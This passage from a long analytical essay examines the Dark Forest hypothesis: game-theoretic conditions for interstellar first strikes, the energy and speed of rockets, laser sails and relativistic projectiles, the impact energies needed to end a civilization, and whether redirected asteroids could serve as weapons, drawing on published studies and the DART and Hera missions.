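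This result is stronger than Ou's in one respect, since it doesn't require any civilization to be hostile or even particularly afraid. But an anonymous attacker doesn't fear retaliation, so the term 1 − q, the main restraint on attacks in Ou's game, drops out. The result also depends on v, because if destroying a distant planet is worth less to each civilization than a strike costs, c/v is above 1 and no one attacks.

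Kwan Hong Tan's two preprints from September 2026 are the closest to Ou's approach. In *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game*, as Dam reports, a civilization strikes first if and only if μ is at least C/D. In the usual notation of such games, μ would be the probability it assigns to the other side being hostile, C what it loses by striking and D the damage that striking prevents. Ou's threshold has the same form: the expected loss from striking, (1 − q)qM + K, divided by the loss from a strike by the other side, qM. Tan also concludes that a dark forest requires an effective first strike. *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?* simulates civilizations entering and leaving a bounded galaxy. Tan finds a dark forest only under some conditions and calls it a "phase" rather than a universal equilibrium.

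In all these games, the case for shooting first is strong when a strike takes few resources and nearly always works, and most of the games assume both conditions.

### Where physics enters

Ou's two-player game is abstract, so applying it to astronomy and engineering requires deciding which physical facts determine each symbol. Its proofs do not cover this interpretation. A natural reading is that travel determines K and the delay, while weapons and defences determine q.

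K can be measured in joules and tonnes but M can't, so comparing them takes a judgement about how much a civilization would sacrifice to lower its risk of extinction. With q = 0.9 and r = 0.2, striking cuts the chance of dying from 18% to 9%, and is worthwhile if K is below 9% of M. Ou decides the comparison in advance by assuming that M is far larger than K, though he grants that interstellar strikes may need so much energy that K is no longer negligible. The game also leaves out the option of spending K on defence. In the same example, defences that halve an attack's chance of success, from 90% to 45%, would also cut the chance of dying to 9%. They would protect the civilization from attackers it has not found as well, whereas a strike removes only one neighbour.

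A longer delay raises π, because a harmless neighbour has more time to become dangerous, but it lowers q, because the target has more time to move, spread out or build defences. Striking is the safer choice when q is above (1 − π)/2, so raising π by 0.1 lowers the required q by only 0.05. If an extra century of travel makes the neighbour 10 percentage points more likely to be a threat but makes the strike more than 5 points less likely to succeed, the extra distance weakens the case for striking.

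Delay also matters in a way the formulas leave out. The expected loss from striking, (1 − q)qM + K, does not contain r. The game assumes that a successful strike prevents any attack by the other side, but between stars it prevents only attacks that have not been launched when it arrives. If two civilizations 50 light-years apart fire at each other within a few years, the weapons pass on the way and neither strike protects the side that launched it. A strike at nearly the speed of light prevents only attacks that the neighbour would launch more than 50 years later, and one at 1% of light speed prevents only attacks more than 5,000 years later. The r in the threshold should therefore be the probability that the neighbour launches an attack after that interval, which may be much smaller than the probability that it ever attacks.

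Even if the weapons never cross in flight, two civilizations that both decide to strike cannot both be first. If each is equally likely to strike first, a striker facing another striker dies with probability q − q²/2 instead of q − q². By the same calculation with π = 0.1, striking becomes the safer choice when its chance of success reaches about 62%, up from 45%. Slow weapons raise this threshold further, so the speed of interstellar travel matters as much to the argument as the energy it takes.

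## What it costs and how long it takes to reach another star

Under Ou's threshold, a strike is cheap if it takes little energy and material compared with what the attacker stands to lose. The energy needed depends on how soon the weapon must arrive. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) recounts that the probe Voyager 1 left the region dominated by the Sun's particles in 2012 at 17 kilometres a second. At that speed it would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Humanity could easily supply the energy and material for a weapon that slow, but it would be useless to an attacker who feared a technological explosion in the target civilization before the weapon arrived. Cheap interstellar travel therefore has to mean using little energy to reach a speed high enough that the target is still beatable when the weapon gets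 there.

### The energy in a moving tonne

An object of mass m moving at speed v has the kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. At everyday speeds this is almost exactly the familiar ½mv². Close to c, γ grows without limit, which is why no amount of energy can bring an object to light speed itself. For an object of one tonne:

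| Speed | Kinetic energy | Share of humanity's yearly energy | Time the Sun takes to emit as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 4.5 × 10^15 J | 0.0007% | 0.01 billionths of a second |
| 0.1c | 4.5 × 10^17 J | 0.08% | 1.2 billionths of a second |
| 0.5c | 1.4 × 10^19 J | 2.3% | 37 billionths of a second |
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10^20 J | 19% | 310 billionths of a second |

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10^20 J. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 J every second.

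A tonne moving at a tenth of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in six and a half hours, and a tonne at 0.9c has about ten weeks' worth. A Type I civilization, which uses roughly 10^17 watts, would use the larger amount in twenty minutes. A civilization somewhat above our own level would therefore have little trouble producing this much energy. Transferring it to the object is far harder, and the energy required depends on whether the engine travels with the object.

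### Why rockets do badly

A rocket uses most of its fuel to accelerate the rest of its fuel. Its final speed depends on the speed w at which it throws its exhaust backwards and on its mass ratio, which is its mass at the start divided by its mass when the tanks are empty. Well below the speed of light,

v = w × ln(mass ratio).

Each increase in speed equal to the exhaust speed, w, multiplies the starting mass by 2.7. The best chemical propellant has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second, according to Bailer-Jones. A chemical rocket would therefore need a mass ratio about 2,900 digits long to reach 0.1c, which is impossible for any civilization, however rich.

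Near the speed of light the equation becomes

v/c = tanh[(w/c) × ln(mass ratio)],

where tanh is a function that approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the rocket never reaches c. Solved for the mass ratio, this is

mass ratio = [(1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)]^(c/2w).

The best rocket that physics allows would turn all its fuel into light and send the light out of the back, so that w = c. To fly past a star at 0.9c, such a photon rocket needs a mass ratio of √19, or about 4.4. Gibbs (1996) gets the same result from conservation of energy and momentum. The rocket starts with no momentum, so the momentum of the light must end up equal and opposite to that of the ship. The light must also carry away all the energy the ship loses. Together these conditions require γ(1 + v/c) − 1 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram of payload, which is 3.4 at 0.9c.

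A rocket that stops at its destination has to lose all the speed it gained. It must carry its braking fuel while it accelerates, which squares the mass ratio, from 4.4 to 19. Gibbs makes the same comparison for a crew travelling to the star Vega, 27 light-years away, at an acceleration of one Earth gravity. If they fly past without stopping, they need 57 kilograms of fuel per kilogram of payload. If they stop, they need 886 kilograms and arrive about a year later.

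Nobody knows how to build a photon rocket. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that a fusion rocket could reach an exhaust speed of about 0.084c after allowing for the mass of its engine. At that exhaust speed, a rocket would need a starting mass of about 38 million tonnes to accelerate a one-tonne projectile to 0.9c.

Slower fusion ships look more feasible, but they would still need a lot of energy. In the 1970s the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, an uncrewed ship of more than 50,000 tonnes, almost all of it fuel. Lasers would ignite 250 fuel pellets a second for four years and bring a 450-tonne payload to 0.12c, fast enough to fly past Barnard's Star, six light-years away, in about half a century. The designers expected each three-gram pellet to release 170 gigajoules, which gives a total of about 2.8 × 10^21 J. That is nearly five years of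 humanity's entire energy supply, enough that the ship could endanger its builders. About a ninth of the energy would go to the payload. Bailer-Jones notes that laser fusion has so far yielded ten thousand times less energy per pellet than Daedalus needs, at a rate of one or two pellets a day.

### Leaving the engine at home

Leaving the launcher at home avoids most of this waste because the spacecraft doesn't have to accelerate its own fuel. The best-studied version is the laser sail, a thin mirror pushed by laser light. The physicist Robert Forward proposed it in 1962, soon after the invention of the laser.

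Well below the speed of light, c, a perfect mirror of mass m that receives light energy E reaches a speed v of about 2E/(mc). The share of the laser's energy that becomes motion is then about v/c, so slow sails waste nearly all of it. Bailer-Jones calculates that a ten-gram sail needs 11 gigawatt-hours to reach 0.085c, and by the same approximation less than a tenth of that becomes motion. The larger problem is that the beam spreads. A one-megawatt laser, about the most powerful that can run for long today, would need well over a year to deliver the energy, and long before then the beam would be hundreds of kilometres wide and mostly miss the sail. The laser therefore has to deliver the energy within minutes, which takes something like 100 gigawatts and an array of telescopes about a kilometre across. Kulkarni, Lubin and Zhang (2017), in *Relativistic spacecraft propelled by directed energy*,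 found that this spreading limits a sail's top speed, and suggested bouncing the light back so that it pushes more than once.

*Project Setu* (2026) describes a 100-gigawatt array on the ground that would bring a two-gram probe to 0.2c within a few million kilometres. The probe would be a weak weapon, with the energy of about 900 tonnes of TNT. According to *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), the speed a given laser can give a projectile falls with the fourth root of the projectile's mass, so a laser that sends 3.6 grams at 0.2c would send a kilogram at 0.049c and 100 kilograms at 0.015c. If the rule holds for larger masses, a tonne would travel at under 0.01c, with less energy than a one-megaton bomb, and take about 5,700 years to cross 50 light-years.

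None of this hardware exists yet. Solar sails such as Japan's IKAROS have flown, but laser-driven sails are "still at the concept and early experiment stage", according to *Propellantless space exploration* (2025). Bailer-Jones adds that no known material is both light enough and able to survive the beam, though laboratories have made some progress. The hypothesis needs some civilizations to be far enough ahead of us to build much larger launchers, so it doesn't depend on what humanity can build in 2026.

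The strike cost, K, also depends on whether a civilization already has a launcher, because the laser costs far more than each sail. A civilization that built a launcher only to attack a neighbour would have to include its full cost in K, while one that already had a launcher for exploration would count only the energy and material for the shot. Ou's simulations show that a lower K can change the outcome a great deal.

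### Striking is cheaper than settling, up to a point

A settler has to slow down on arrival, many light-years from its launcher, whereas a weapon does not, because its speed does the damage. Laser sails as usually designed cannot brake, so they can only fly past. A settler launched from home must therefore carry a braking rocket, and the launcher has to accelerate the rocket and its fuel along with the payload.

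The extra launch mass needed to stop depends heavily on speed. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, each kilogram that stops requires a launch mass of about 3.3 kilograms at 0.1c, 670 kilograms at 0.5c, and 450 tonnes at 0.8c. With their antimatter rocket, whose exhaust leaves at 0.57c, the figures are only 1.2, 2.6 and 6.9 kilograms. A fission rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter to stop 30 grams from 0.99c. Because a weapon doesn't have to stop, a settler of the same weight needs only a few times its launch mass at 0.1c. At 0.5c or more, the settler can need hundreds or hundreds of thousands of times as much, unless it has antimatter.

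Two things could narrow the gap between the energy needed to settle a star system and the energy needed to attack it. First, Bailer-Jones describes magnetic and electric sails that would slow a ship by dragging on the thin gas between the stars. They would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so only heavy ships could use them. Second, a settler may weigh far less than a weapon. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator, their name for a self-copying machine like Tipler's, could weigh 30 grams. Their main argument is that a one-gram acorn can build an oak. Stopping such a replicator from 0.5c with a fusion rocket takes a launch mass of 20 kilograms, so any heavier projectile takes more energy to launch at the same speed. If replicators can be that small, settling may take less energy than attacking, which makes the absence of settlers on Earth harder to explain.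 If they must weigh anything like the 500 tonnes of an older design, settling takes vastly more energy.

A projectile launched at Earth from 50 light-years away has to travel about 37 billion times Earth's diameter, so it will need to navigate and correct its course. Bailer-Jones thinks spacecraft could navigate by measuring the angles between nearby stars or by timing the X-ray pulses of spinning neutron stars.

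Aliens at the destination would find it hard to tell a weapon from a fast probe. Bailer-Jones remarks that "anything moving at 10% the speed of light can be interpreted as a weapon", and asks what they would make of a whole swarm heading towards them. The laser that launched the swarm could also serve as a weapon. Fast exploration could therefore start Liu's chain of suspicion even if nobody meant harm.

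### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg extended the idea of a launcher at home to intergalactic travel. They wanted to show that a civilization able to settle its own galaxy could also settle others, so the Fermi paradox would apply to millions of galaxies.

The plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun as more solar collectors, which power more mining. If turning rock into working collectors takes five years, Mercury is used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four, and collectors surround the Sun.

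The swarm then powers launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate a probe with magnets. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy and that the launchers transfer half of that to the probes. In their most demanding scenario, the launchers fire 15-tonne probes at 0.8c, two for each of 760 million galaxies. Nearly all of each probe's mass is the fusion rocket that will stop its 30-gram replicator. Launching all the probes takes 1.4 × 10^30 J, which the swarm would supply in six hours. With 500-tonne replicators, supplying the energy would take 11,400 years.

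For a single probe, the launcher would draw about 1.8 × 10^21 J, or three years of humanity's present energy supply. The whole undertaking is trivial only for a Type II civilization. Strikes would use very little of such a civilization's energy, since the same swarm could accelerate more than 500,000 one-tonne projectiles to 0.9c every second. Such a civilization could also power ships for large populations. By the calculation in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, the Sun's output could accelerate tens of thousands of ten-billion-tonne ships at one Earth gravity.

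These figures cover only energy, and the launcher might be the harder part. A coilgun accelerating a projectile at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be about 120 million kilometres long, four fifths of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to reach 0.9c. To reach 0.1c, it would have to be slightly longer than the distance to the Moon. Lasers and particle beams don't need a barrel, but their beams have to stay narrow over a similar distance.

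Dust also raises the energy needed. At 0.05c to 0.1c, a centimetre of graphite or quartz should stop all but the largest grains, according to simulations that Bailer-Jones cites. But at 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes per galaxy at that speed so that one gets through. They also warn that space within a galaxy is much dustier than space between galaxies. An attacker who wanted a high chance of success would therefore need several shots at each target. This hardly matters to a Type II civilization, but a civilization like ours would use four years of its energy to launch ten one-tonne projectiles at 0.9c, even if the launcher wasted only half.

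### How the target grows during the flight

A weapon travelling at 0.1c takes 500 years to cross 50 light-years. If the target civilization becomes 1% more capable each year, it will be about 145 times as capable when the weapon arrives as it was at launch (1.01^500). The attacker's information was already 50 years old at launch, so the target will be about 240 times as capable as the attacker observed.

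Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes to a video about interstellar war, describe an invasion fleet that takes 168 years to travel 42 light-years at a quarter of light speed. A fleet arriving in 2023 would have left in 1855, with information about Earth from 1813. Its commanders would have prepared to face wooden warships and muskets, but by 2023 Earth had nuclear weapons.

How long an attack can take and still succeed depends on the attacker's lead. Suppose an attack works as long as the target, when the weapon arrives, is no more than a hundred times as capable as it looked to the attacker. If the target's capability grows 1% a year, it reaches that limit in about 463 years. The light's journey to the attacker and the weapon's journey back must both fit within that time.

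| Speed of weapon | Flight over 50 light-years | Target's growth since the attacker's last sight of it | Greatest distance at which a hundredfold margin is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 5,000 years | beyond any sensible figure | 4.6 light-years |
| 0.1c | 500 years | 240-fold | 42 light-years |
| 0.5c | 100 years | 4.4-fold | 154 light-years |
| 0.9c | 56 years | 2.9-fold | 219 light-years |
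| Light speed | 50 years | 2.7-fold | 231 light-years |

Most of the gain from a faster weapon comes between 0.1c and 0.5c. Going faster than that saves little time, because the attacker's information is old at any weapon speed. If the target grows by 2% a year, all the distances in the last column halve, and a weapon at 0.01c can't reach any star before the margin is gone.

The 1% growth rate is a fairly arbitrary assumption. No civilization may be able to grow steadily for five centuries, and a more capable target isn't necessarily safer. A civilization that used 145 times as much energy as humanity does now would still fall well short of Type I, and if it had stayed on one planet, a fast enough projectile might still kill it. Growth could also stop once a civilization had worked out most of what physics allows. A slow weapon would then work as well as a fast one, but the attacker would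 no longer have a technological explosion to fear. Expecting the target to grow faster strengthens the motive for striking but weakens the case for using a slow weapon.

The attacker's technology is also improving, which is another reason to delay an attack. A weapon launched today at 0.01c reaches a target 50 light-years away in 5,000 years. If the attacker develops a 0.1c weapon within the next 4,500 years and launches it immediately, the faster weapon will arrive first. A civilization with slow weapons that might develop faster ones should wait, unless it thinks it might not survive the delay.

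### Which speeds and costs are enough

At around 0.01c, energy is hardly a constraint, but in Liu's version a weapon that slow is useless against a growing civilization beyond the very nearest stars. The berserker version still works at such speeds, because a self-copying probe that settled in a planetary system before anyone there discovered radio is already in place when a civilization begins to advance. Long (2013), in *Starship Musings*, estimates that crossing the galaxy at 0.1c would take a million years. At a tenth of that speed it would take ten million, still a small part of the galaxy's age.

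At 0.1c, a civilization with a hundredfold margin could attack perhaps a thousand stars within about 40 light-years. Accelerating each tonne to that speed would take only hours of an energy supply like humanity's, plus losses. That might make the nearest neighbours dangerous to one another, but it would not keep civilizations silent across a galaxy where they were typically hundreds of light-years apart.

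At about 0.5c and above, the delay is close to the minimum that light allows, and Liu's reasoning can apply across some 150 to 200 light-years, a region with tens of thousands of stars. The attacker needs a launcher that stays at home, because a fusion rocket that could reach the same speed would have to be enormous. It also needs an energy supply well above ours, since accelerating a single tonne to 0.9c would take a large part of humanity's energy output for a year. Somewhere above Type I, energy is no longer a constraint, and by Type II even a wasteful attacker could fire at every star in range.

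A projectile also needs enough mass. The gram-scale sails that engineers now design would be fast enough, but each would carry less energy than a kiloton of TNT. A projectile can't deliver much more energy than its launcher gave it, so the size of the launcher an attacker has to build depends on how much energy it takes to end a civilization.

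## How much a strike must destroy, and whether a redirected asteroid can do it

Ending a civilization could mean wrecking its agriculture, killing everyone on its planet or reducing the planet to rubble. The last would take hundreds of billions of times as much energy as the first.

### What each level of destruction takes

The lowest level of destruction is a global catastrophe. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) put the threshold at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide, which would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT (4 × 10^20 J). They expected such an impact to end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people.

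The Chicxulub impact, which killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, was about a thousand times more powerful. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a Founders Pledge report for philanthropists, gives its energy as 100 million megatons, or 4 × 10^23 J. Sagan and Ostro describe burning forests, darkness too deep for photosynthesis, acid rain and a fall in temperature of 10 °C or more, followed by a long warming. About three quarters of all species died out. *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) reports that only a few cold-blooded species survived among land animals heavier than 25 kilograms, but about 90% of bony fish species did. An impact of this size would probably end a civilization like ours, but it might not kill everyone, since people can store food, dig shelters and generate power without sunlight.

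Killing every living thing on a planet takes far more energy. Sloan and colleagues used the tardigrade, a tiny animal that can survive a few minutes at 150 °C, as their test case and calculated that heating Earth's oceans by 100 °C would take 5.6 × 10^26 J. Boiling them away takes about 3 × 10^27 J, according to *Risks for Life on Proxima b from Sterilizing Impacts* (2020). Both figures assume that all the energy goes into the water, but in a real impact much of it goes into rock or back into space. In *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (2022), Citron and Stewart extrapolated from simulations of very large collisions that vaporizing the oceans takes an object more than 700 kilometres wide, which would carry roughly 10^29 J at 20 kilometres a second. Even then, microbes deep underground could survive. Melting the whole surface would kill them too, but that takes an object 2,000 to 2,700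 kilometres wide, about the size of Pluto.

To break a planet apart, an attacker has to lift every piece of it out of the gravity of the rest. For a planet of mass M, radius R and uniform density, this takes an energy of 3GM²/(5R), where G is the gravitational constant. For Earth, that is about 2 × 10^32 J.

| Effect on a planet like Earth | Energy | Time the Sun takes to emit as much |
|---|---|---|
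| Global catastrophe, with billions of survivors | 4 × 10^20 J | a millionth of a second |
| Mass extinction like Chicxulub | 4 × 10^23 J | a thousandth of a second |
| Boiling the oceans, with no energy wasted | 3 × 10^27 J | 9 seconds |
| Boiling the oceans by an impact | about 10^29 J | 4 minutes |
| Melting the whole surface by an impact | 2.5 to 6 × 10^30 J | 2 to 5 hours |
| Breaking the planet apart | 2 × 10^32 J | a week |

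No single energy figure applies to a civilization that lives on many bodies, because the attacker must strike each one successfully. If each strike has a 90% chance of success and the civilization occupies ten worlds, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The attacker could instead blow up the star, as the photoid does in Liu's novel. By the same formula, tearing the Sun apart would take at least 2 × 10^41 J, about as much energy as it emits in 19 million years.

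### Why survivors matter

A first strike is meant to remove a possible threat, so it must leave no one able to strike back, now or later. In Dam's model, a strike eliminates its target only if it removes all of the target's capacity to do damage. That capacity includes weapons and "a warning that brings someone else's strike", so a few survivors with a radio transmitter would still have some. An impact at Sagan and Ostro's threshold would therefore fail, because it would leave most of humanity alive.

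A strike that leaves survivors able to reply can be worse for the attacker than leaving the neighbour alone. In the game in Ou's *Dark Forest Theory*, a failed strike reveals the attacker and draws a reply. Suppose that a strike by either side has a 60% chance of leaving nobody able to reply, and that the neighbour is only 10% likely ever to attack. An attacker who waits has a 6% chance of being destroyed (0.1 × 0.6). An attacker who strikes has a 40% chance of leaving survivors, so even if the strike uses no resources, it helps only if those survivors have less than a 15% chance of destroying the attacker in return (0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06). An undamaged neighbour's chance would be 60%, so even a failed strike has to cut that by three quarters, and the damage has to last. Survivors who still had libraries might rebuild within a few centuries, and they would then have a new reason to attack.

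To destroy a civilization confined to one planet, an attacker needs at least an impact like Chicxulub, and preferably a way to check the result and strike again. It needs to sterilize the planet only if it also fears whatever might evolve there next. On Earth, human civilization arose 66 million years after Chicxulub.

### The weapon that is already there

A redirected asteroid can hit a planet with far more energy than the attacker used to redirect it, because the asteroid was already moving fast around its star. This is the strongest reason to think that anyone who can operate in a planetary system could easily destroy a planet there.

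Take a rock 10 kilometres wide, with a mass of about 1.4 × 10^15 kilograms. At 20 kilometres a second, a typical speed for an asteroid hitting Earth, it carries

½ × 1.4 × 10^15 kg × (20,000 m/s)² ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 J,

about two thirds of the energy of Chicxulub. Changing its speed by one metre a second takes only

½ × 1.4 × 10^15 kg × (1 m/s)² ≈ 7 × 10^14 J,

measured by someone riding on the rock. That is about 160 kilotons of TNT, the yield of a single medium-sized nuclear warhead. The impact would release 400 million times as much.

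The push takes much more energy than this minimum, because the attacker has to throw something backwards to move the asteroid forwards. One way is to use a mass driver, an electric launcher that flings pieces of the asteroid into space. If it threw them at a kilometre a second, it would have to eject a thousandth of the asteroid's mass and would use 7 × 10^17 J. Over ten years, it would need about two gigawatts, the output of two large power stations, and would throw out four tonnes of rock a second. This would be a big industrial project, but the impact would deliver about 400,000 times the energy put in.

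*Colder Wars*, an essay that compares space warfare with nuclear strategy, describes several more advantages of using an asteroid. An attacker could work in the far outskirts of the target system, where nobody is looking, and coat the rock with soot to make it hard to see. Lasers dug into the rock could shoot down interceptors, and they need only delay the defenders until impact. Survivors who examined the debris would find only material from their own system, so they could not tell who had attacked them. *Colder Wars* therefore concludes that retaliation would often fail or hit the wrong party. If survivors took the impact for a natural disaster, they would not look for an attacker, and the attacker would risk much less from a failed strike than in Ou's game.

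### Lead time and the right orbit

A push of one metre a second is enough only if the attacker makes it years in advance and chooses the right asteroid. Pushing an asteroid forwards moves it into a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete, so it falls further behind its original position with each orbit. For a nearly circular orbit, the shift is about three times the push multiplied by the time elapsed. A push of one metre a second therefore shifts the asteroid by about 95,000 kilometres after one year and about 950,000 kilometres, or two and a half times the distance to the Moon, after ten.

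This shift mainly changes when the rock reaches a given point and has much less effect on its path. A suitable rock must therefore be on an orbit that crosses the planet's orbit, or very nearly does, and be due at the crossing at almost the same time as the planet. At 30 kilometres a second, a shift of 950,000 kilometres changes the arrival time by about nine hours, and Earth moves by its own width in seven minutes. So an attacker with a decade and a push of one metre a second needs a rock that would otherwise miss Earth by nine hours or less, and must time its arrival to within a few minutes.

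In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids a kilometre or more wide that crossed Earth's orbit. Sagan and Ostro calculated that about one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. They estimated that there were about 2,000 such asteroids in total, which implies a suitable one every five years or so. One of the best candidates, 1991 OA, would have needed nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons to hit Earth in 2070.

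Rocks big enough to repeat Chicxulub are much rarer. Sagan and Ostro estimated that there are 320,000 objects at least 100 metres wide and 2,000 at least a kilometre wide. If the numbers keep falling at that rate, only about a dozen are at least 10 kilometres wide, and a suitable one passes about once in 800 years. An attacker could shorten the wait by pushing the rock harder, or by first steering it past another planet, whose gravity would bend its path.

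The remote bodies that *Colder Wars* recommends are harder to use than the essay suggests. In the Kuiper Belt, at 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun, a body on a circular orbit has to lose about 3.7 kilometres a second before it will fall as far as Earth's orbit. For the mass in the example, that takes at least 9 × 10^21 J, or fifteen years of humanity's energy supply, and the fall lasts 46 years. In the Oort Cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun, a body at 5,000 times Earth's distance has to lose only about 400 metres a second, but its fall takes some 62,000 years. Comets from that far out would make better weapons, because Sagan and Ostro note that they can release up to ten times the energy of an asteroid of similar size and that Earth might have only a few months' warning.

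Asteroids also can't easily boil a planet's oceans. Sloan and colleagues found only 19 known asteroids massive enough, even if all their impact energy went into heating the water. By Citron and Stewart's figure, only Ceres, about 940 kilometres wide, is massive enough. Moving Ceres from the asteroid belt to Earth's orbit would require changing its speed by about five kilometres a second, which takes about 10^28 J, three times the energy needed to boil the oceans directly. An asteroid strike releases far more energy than it takes to redirect the asteroid only if the asteroid already passes close to the target.

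### What DART and Hera have measured

Sagan and Ostro worried that technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth would let people deflect them towards it. Hitting the planet is harder than missing it, they wrote, but not by orders of magnitude, and they knew of no other way for a few nuclear weapons to destroy global civilization. They thought the misuse of such technology was probably more likely than a natural catastrophe, which had a chance of one in a few thousand per century. They therefore recommended searching for asteroids at once but waiting to develop the means of deflection until somebody found a dangerous one.

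On 26 September 2022, NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The impact shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes, according to *The ESA Hera Mission* (Michel, Küppers and colleagues, 2026). The percentage change in orbital period is about three times the percentage change in speed, so a 4.6% shorter period means that Dimorphos, which moves at about 17 centimetres a second, changed speed by about 1.5%, or 2.7 millimetres a second.

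That shows that the method works, but it is tiny compared with what an attacker would need. A 10-kilometre rock has about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and changing the rock's speed by one metre a second would take roughly 100 million impacts like DART's.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026. ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* (2026) describes one entire side of Dimorphos as a flattened crater. The rest of the surface looks much as it did in 2022, but Dimorphos now tumbles as it orbits (Greenwood, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*, 2026), and hundreds of previously unseen boulders are circling the two asteroids. Hera should move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the interior of Dimorphos.

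These findings matter more to an attacker than to a defender. The rock and dust that DART blasted off gave Dimorphos an extra push, whose size depends on the asteroid's internal structure. A defender can tolerate this uncertainty because the asteroid only has to miss. An attacker has to hit a planet, so it can't rely on a single impact of uncertain strength. Sagan and Ostro gave a similar warning about nuclear explosions. A sudden velocity change of more than about one metre a second would break up most asteroids, so the sensible method is to "herd" the asteroid with a series of smaller explosions and measure its orbit after each one. It would also be hard to install a mass driver on a tumbling asteroid surrounded by boulders.

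### The case against asteroid weapons

Founders Pledge thinks Sagan overstated the danger. It argues that asteroids are poor weapons because they are indiscriminate, slow and easy to see, can be used only once, can be deflected again, and are available only if a suitable one is nearby. It quotes researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who concluded that even asteroids no more destructive than nuclear weapons would take months at best to hit after the decision to attack.

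Several of these objections apply to states on Earth but not to an interstellar attacker. A first strike is meant to destroy indiscriminately, and *MAD with Aliens* (2013) points out that worries about global effects disappear when the two biospheres are light-years apart. A delay of months or even decades adds little to a flight that took centuries. The fact that each rock works only once also matters little if there are others.

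A much more serious objection is that the target can deflect the rock. As Founders Pledge points out, the attacker has to hit Earth, while the defender only has to make the rock miss. With ten years' warning, changing the rock's speed by about 7 millimetres a second is enough to shift it by Earth's radius. That is about 150 times less than the change in the example above. With one year's warning, the defender needs about 7 centimetres a second, and with one month's, about 2.5 metres a second. Breaking the rock up can also help if it is done early enough. If the pieces fly apart at a metre a second for a year, they spread over tens of thousands of kilometres, and many of them miss. *Colder Wars* argues that blowing the rock up would not help because the same mass would still be on its way, but that is true only shortly before impact.

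The attacker is already on the rock and can correct its course after each deflection. *Colder Wars* says it isn't clear who would win such a contest. But a defender has to notice the rock early and be able to push something that large. Humanity could not do it today with impacts like DART's, since changing a 10-kilometre rock's velocity by even 7 millimetres a second would take about 700,000 of them. A civilization with long experience of moving asteroids might find it fairly easy. Whether a strike succeeds therefore depends largely on how advanced the target's space technology is when the attack begins.

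Founders Pledge also doubts that anyone able to move large asteroids at will would choose them as weapons, because they could build faster ones, such as powerful lasers. It concedes that asteroids could become more appealing as weapons once people live on other worlds, since a settlement on Mars would be closer to the asteroid belt and would not suffer the climatic effects of an impact on Earth. An alien machine in the asteroid belt would have the same advantages.

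### Getting to the target first

To redirect an asteroid, an attacker must first cross interstellar space and stop in the target's system. With the fusion rocket that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, stopping from a tenth of light speed multiplies the launch mass by about 3.3, so a 500-tonne probe would weigh 1,650 tonnes at launch and take 7 × 10^20 J to accelerate, about fifteen months of humanity's energy supply. A 10-kilometre rock would deliver more than 300 times as much energy on impact. Using the target's own asteroids therefore saves a lot of energy but doesn't save time.

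Redirecting an asteroid takes longer than striking the planet directly, because the probe must build its equipment, find a rock, push it and wait for it to hit. On the growth assumptions used earlier, a projectile at a tenth of light speed is useful out to about 42 light-years. If the extra steps take another century, the limit shrinks to about 33 light-years and the number of stars within range falls by half.

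The probe would also have to build a two-gigawatt plant on an asteroid out of local rock, which would require something close to Tipler's self-copying machine. A civilization that could send one could settle the system instead, which again raises the question of why nobody has settled ours.

One good reply is that a slow probe would be enough if, like Brin's deadly probes, it arrived long before its victims discovered radio, because it would have had time to map the asteroids and choose one.

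A young civilization also has no space defences. Humans have used radio since the 1890s, but by 1994 astronomers had found only about one in twenty of the kilometre-sized asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. Founders Pledge writes that humanity has since tracked the vast majority of asteroids. This is true only of the large ones, and nobody had deflected an asteroid before 2022. For about a century, a machine in the asteroid belt could have redirected a large rock towards Earth without anyone noticing or being able to stop it. No such rock has arrived, which is some evidence, though not strong, that there is no alert and hostile machine in the solar system.

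Both replies support the berserker version of the hypothesis. They support Liu's version much less, because an attacker that has only just spotted its neighbour would lose time by stopping to look for an asteroid. It could instead send a projectile that never slows down, but then its launcher would have to supply all the impact energy.

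## Antimatter and projectiles near the speed of light

An attacker has to supply all of a projectile's energy at launch, but a civilization that sends large ships between the stars at high speed supplies energy on that scale for every voyage. It would hardly need to develop a weapon, because the ship, or the fuel inside it, could already ruin a planet. The clearest example is a ship that runs on antimatter.

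### Annihilation

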